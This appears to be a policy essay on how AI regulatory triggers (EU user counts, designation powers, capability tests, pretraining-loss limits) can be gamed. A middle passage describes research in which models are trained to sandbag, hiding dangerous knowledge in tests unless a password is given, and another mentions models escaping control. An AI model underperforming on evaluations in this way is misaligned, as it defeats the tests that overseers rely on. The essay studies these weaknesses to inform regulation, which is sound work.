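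In February 2024 the messaging app Telegram reported 41 million EU users. When a new figure was due that August, it said only that it had "significantly fewer" than 45 million. The Financial Times reported that the Commission was investigating whether Telegram had given accurate numbers, and that EU officials thought the true figure was probably above the threshold.

Telegram had also begun to say that only some of its features made it an online platform. Private messages don't count under the Act, whereas public channels can, so Telegram could reduce its total without losing users. The Commission drew a similar distinction in January 2026, when it designated WhatsApp because of its public channels and left private messaging out. The published figures don't show whether Telegram understated its users, relied on a favourable but lawful definition, or simply had fewer than 45 million.

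Other companies have gone to court over how their users are counted. The fashion retailer Zalando had about 83 million monthly users but argued that only about 31 million counted. It sells its own stock as well as other sellers' goods, and only the other sellers' listings make it a platform. It based the 31 million estimate on those sellers' share of sales. The EU's General Court rejected the estimate in September 2025. Zalando couldn't show which customers had seen only its own listings, so the court held that the Commission could count them all. This rule would also be useful in AI laws, because a company couldn't lower its count by keeping poor records.

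Amazon challenged the threshold itself, arguing that online shops don't pose the kind of systemic risk the Act is meant to address, and lost in November 2025. Meta and TikTok challenged the fees they pay for supervision, which depend partly on user numbers. The court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had set out its counting method in the wrong type of legal act, but it left the fees in place while the Commission corrected this.

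ChatGPT shows how quickly a user count can become outdated. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged 11.2 million EU users over the six months to October 2024, 41.3 million over the six months to March 2025 and 120.4 million over the six months to September 2025. The middle figure is almost the same as Telegram's and could have looked just as suspicious on its own. Six months later the average was nearly three times the threshold, and the Commission said it was assessing whether to designate ChatGPT search.

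The EU's AI Act also uses user numbers, but only as evidence of a model's reach, which is one criterion the Commission considers when deciding whether a model below 10^25 FLOP should face the heavier duties. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if it has been made available to at least 10,000 registered business users. The phrase "has been made available" seems broad enough to include customers who reach the model through a reseller. A developer therefore might not be able to stay below 10,000 by selling through a few cloud companies and claiming that the final customers are registered with them.

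In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities. A provider would have to carry out a security assessment once it had either 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Providers can argue about who counts as active, but registered accounts accumulate and are harder to dispute. The draft also required an assessment at launch, so the user thresholds were a second check.

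A launch check matters because user counts come too late for some risks, since a model that helps someone build a weapon is dangerous with a single user. User counts also miss models that a developer uses only internally and open models that people download and run without registering. They cover popular products built on weak models, which makes sense for a law about misinformation or children's safety but not for one about catastrophic risk.

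### Designation and capability tests

Europe's designation power is the most direct response to a developer that stops training at 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Besides reach, it considers the model's size, training data, compute, benchmark results, number of users and the types of input and output it handles. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months.

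DeepSeek-V3 would have been an obvious candidate for designation if the Commission's power to designate models had existed when it came out in December 2024, since it competed with leading models at a third of the compute threshold. The power works best against methods such as distillation, which reach frontier performance with less of the compute that counts toward the threshold. But the Commission has to notice the model and justify the decision, whereas above 10^25 FLOP the provider must notify the Commission and argue for any exemption. A developer that stays below the threshold therefore still gains some time and shifts the burden of proof to the Commission.

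American proposals give officials less freedom to change the threshold. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to submit models above 10^26 operations for government testing before release. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it. That protects developers from an overreaching official, but it could leave an outdated threshold in place for years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) complained that Congress may take several years to act, and that AI can be transformed in that time.

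Capability tests can also replace the compute threshold. Under an executive order of June 2026, the US government is to test models against classified benchmarks. That summer, thezvi reported that the White House had sent OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a draft framework for testing frontier models. The White House called it voluntary, but he expected it to be mandatory in practice. Keeping the benchmarks secret makes it hard for a developer to aim for a score just below the line. However, an honest developer also can't know beforehand whether its model will pass, and would struggle to challenge a bad result.

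A developer that can't see the questions could still make its model do worse on them. Van der Weij and colleagues showed in *AI Sandbagging* (2024) that developers could train models to hide dangerous knowledge in tests unless the user entered a password, while performing normally on other questions. The study doesn't show that any company has done this to avoid regulation. Volkswagen, however, did cheat on emissions tests, fitting about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an official test and reduced pollution while it lasted.

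A tester with access to the weights can reduce this risk by briefly training the model to bring out hidden capabilities. Testing still happens late because it requires a trained model. If the law applies only at release, the developer may already have used the model internally for months.

A capability test's effects also depend on how high legislators set the threshold. Under Anthropic's October draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of disaster, meaning more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, according to CNA. Developers could pay the outside evaluators who look for such risks, as long as the payment didn't depend on the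 result.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already is. A developer would hardly need to hold down its results to stay below such a high bar. Amodei proposed something stricter in November. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, he wants regulators to be able to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

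### Limits on pretraining loss

Pretraining loss, the measure of text prediction that Kaplan discusses, is an intermediate measure between compute and capability. Developers also express it as perplexity, and on either scale a lower figure means better prediction. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. On OpenAI's scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's recent models score below 0.8.

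A limit based on a model's loss would block one of the main ways around a compute threshold. A better algorithm lets a developer build a stronger model with the same compute, but the stronger model usually has a lower loss, so it would still reach the limit. Developers can also forecast the loss before a run and track it during training, well before anyone can test the finished model.

But the measure ignores reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's own history shows how much that leaves out. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from reasoning and other training after the first stage. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have permitted most of that progress. No such limit existed, so this isn't evidence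 of avoidance. It does show how far a developer could go by putting its effort into the unmeasured stage. (The figures may contain some error, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during the period and tested on a small amount of data.)

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. It also explains how a developer could fake a bad perplexity score. Perplexity heavily penalises a model for treating text that occurs as impossible, so a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, however capable it was. Auditors would spot that trick immediately, but they might miss a subtler one unless they read the training code and data. They might also struggle to tell whether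 an unusual way of splitting up text was a trick or ordinary research.

A loss limit could also encourage developers to save up improvements. They would keep discovering better pretraining methods that they couldn't use in larger runs, then advance very quickly once somebody relaxed or broke the limit. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as a first step, ideally alongside limits on research into better methods. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, but he thinks a full system for pacing AI development would have to make up for the measure's weaknesses.

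### How the triggers compare

The table includes training compute for comparison.

| Trigger | Who measures it | How a developer could lower it | When it is known | Wrongly catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developer | Train less, distil, use more compute for answers | Before training | Large but unremarkable models | Efficient models |
| Revenue | Developer's accountants | Delay sales or count only its share of them | After the year ends | Big firms with little AI business | Well-funded labs with no product |
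| Research spending | Developer's accountants | Relabel research as product work | When the company sets its budget | Heavy spenders on ordinary AI | Thrifty developers |
| Users | Developer, with checks by the regulator | Exclude features, sell through resellers | Months after release | Popular products with weak models | Internal models and downloaded ones |
| Capability | Government or outside evaluators | Hide abilities during tests | Once the model exists, often near release | Models that test well but do little harm | Abilities that nobody tests or brings out |
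| Pretraining loss | Developer, perhaps with auditors | Shift effort to reinforcement learning, distort the score | Forecast before the run, measured during it | Good text predictors with few dangerous skills | Gains from later training |

Whether a law covers a developer depends on how it combines triggers as well as which ones it uses. California's heavier duties require both compute and revenue, so a developer can avoid them by staying below either threshold. Anthropic's framework also requires very large models, but a developer can then meet the remaining test through either revenue or research spending. Safe Superintelligence could therefore be covered if it spent more than $1 billion a year on research, even without a product to sell.

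A law that applied whenever a developer met any one of the tests would be the hardest to avoid, because the developer would have to keep its compute, revenue, spending, user numbers and capability scores below their thresholds at the same time. It would also cover many more companies by mistake. Legislators could reduce that problem by attaching only light duties, such as a short notification, to each test and requiring audits only for developers that meet two or more.
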